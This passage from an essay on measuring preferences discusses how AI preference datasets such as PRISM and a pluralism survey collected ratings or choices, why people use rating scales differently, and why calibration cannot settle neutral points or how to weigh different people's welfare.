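Surveys of AI users face the same problems. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.

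Participants often disagreed. If Americans saw an answer from their group's most popular model next to answers from three others picked at random, they would choose the popular model's answer only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which got an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26. Some of that spread may come from differences in how people use sliders, but those differences can't explain why people disagree about which of four answers is best.

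Kirk and colleagues used a slider because it lets people show how strongly they prefer an answer, but acknowledged that these ratings are noisier and less comparable between people than rankings. PRISM had no calibration questions, and people rated answers to their own messages, so a low score may come from a strict rater or a bad answer. The study by Benjamin and colleagues, which used a similar slider with a different group of people, is therefore the best guide to how much people's use of the scale varied.

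Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by turning the ratings into wins and losses. Suppose Ruth rates two answers 90 and 40, and Owen rates them 55 and 65. The first answer has the higher average, 72.5 to 52.5, but each answer wins once. Counting wins removes any difference in how Ruth and Owen use the slider, but it also removes the evidence that Ruth may care more. Elsewhere in the study, Kirk and colleagues averaged the raw ratings, which assumes that everyone's points are worth the same.

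Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people to choose between answers instead of rating them. They surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants picked one of four answers, most of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious and secular ones. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey was designed to bring out differences in values, so this result doesn't mean that 59% of users dislike ordinary chatbot answers.

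Their results also show that a survey can miss preferences that none of its options express. When a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, and people explained their choices for 44% of them.

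Asking people to choose between two answers avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. But *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such comparisons hide nuances that ratings preserve, and tend to favour assertive answers. Ratings, however, can exaggerate disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected judgements from 2,296 annotators, measures disagreement partly by the chance that two random annotators give an answer different labels. A strict annotator and a lenient one would count as disagreeing by this measure even if they liked the answer equally.

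Many newer datasets record demographic details about their raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several that report country, age and gender, including one on offensive language that covers 21 countries. These details help researchers study which groups disagree. They are unlikely to help much in correcting for differences in how people use rating scales, because demographic characteristics explained little of that variation in the calibration study.

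### What calibration cannot settle

Suppose calibration worked perfectly, and Joan knew that Ruth had 25 points at stake and Owen 50. The top of the slider in Benjamin and colleagues' survey means the "highest level possible". Ruth and Owen may both rate their own best moments 100 even if Ruth's are far more intense, and Joan couldn't detect the difference by asking them about circles. She has to assume that people who use numbers in the same way and give the same rating also feel the same.

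People could also cheat. If Ruth knew how the correction worked, she could spread her well-being ratings widely but rate all the circles about the same. The correction would then treat her as someone who uses little of the scale and magnify the gap between her ratings of tea and coffee.

Some decisions also require knowing the neutral point, the rating at which a life is neither good nor bad. Kaiser gives the example of comparing a programme that saves lives with one that improves them. Suppose the first gives someone ten more years at 4 out of 10, and the second raises ten people's ratings by 2 points for a year, a gain of 20. If the neutral point is 0, the extra years are worth 40 and the first programme is better. If it is 3, they are worth only 10 and the second is better. Calibration can make two people's 4s mean the same thing without showing where the neutral point is.

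Benjamin and colleagues accept that a common scale is necessary but not sufficient for comparing the welfare of groups. The answers also have to measure the kind of well-being that matters for the decision, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone. The average American did at least as well as when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white Americans did worse. Better calibration might change the size of those gains and losses, but someone would still have to judge whether the gains justify the losses.

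The Brahmin in Robbins's story claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Calibration might show that he just gives high numbers to everything. If some better method showed that he was right, people who count every unit of happiness equally would give his pleasures ten times the weight, but people who count every person equally might refuse to.
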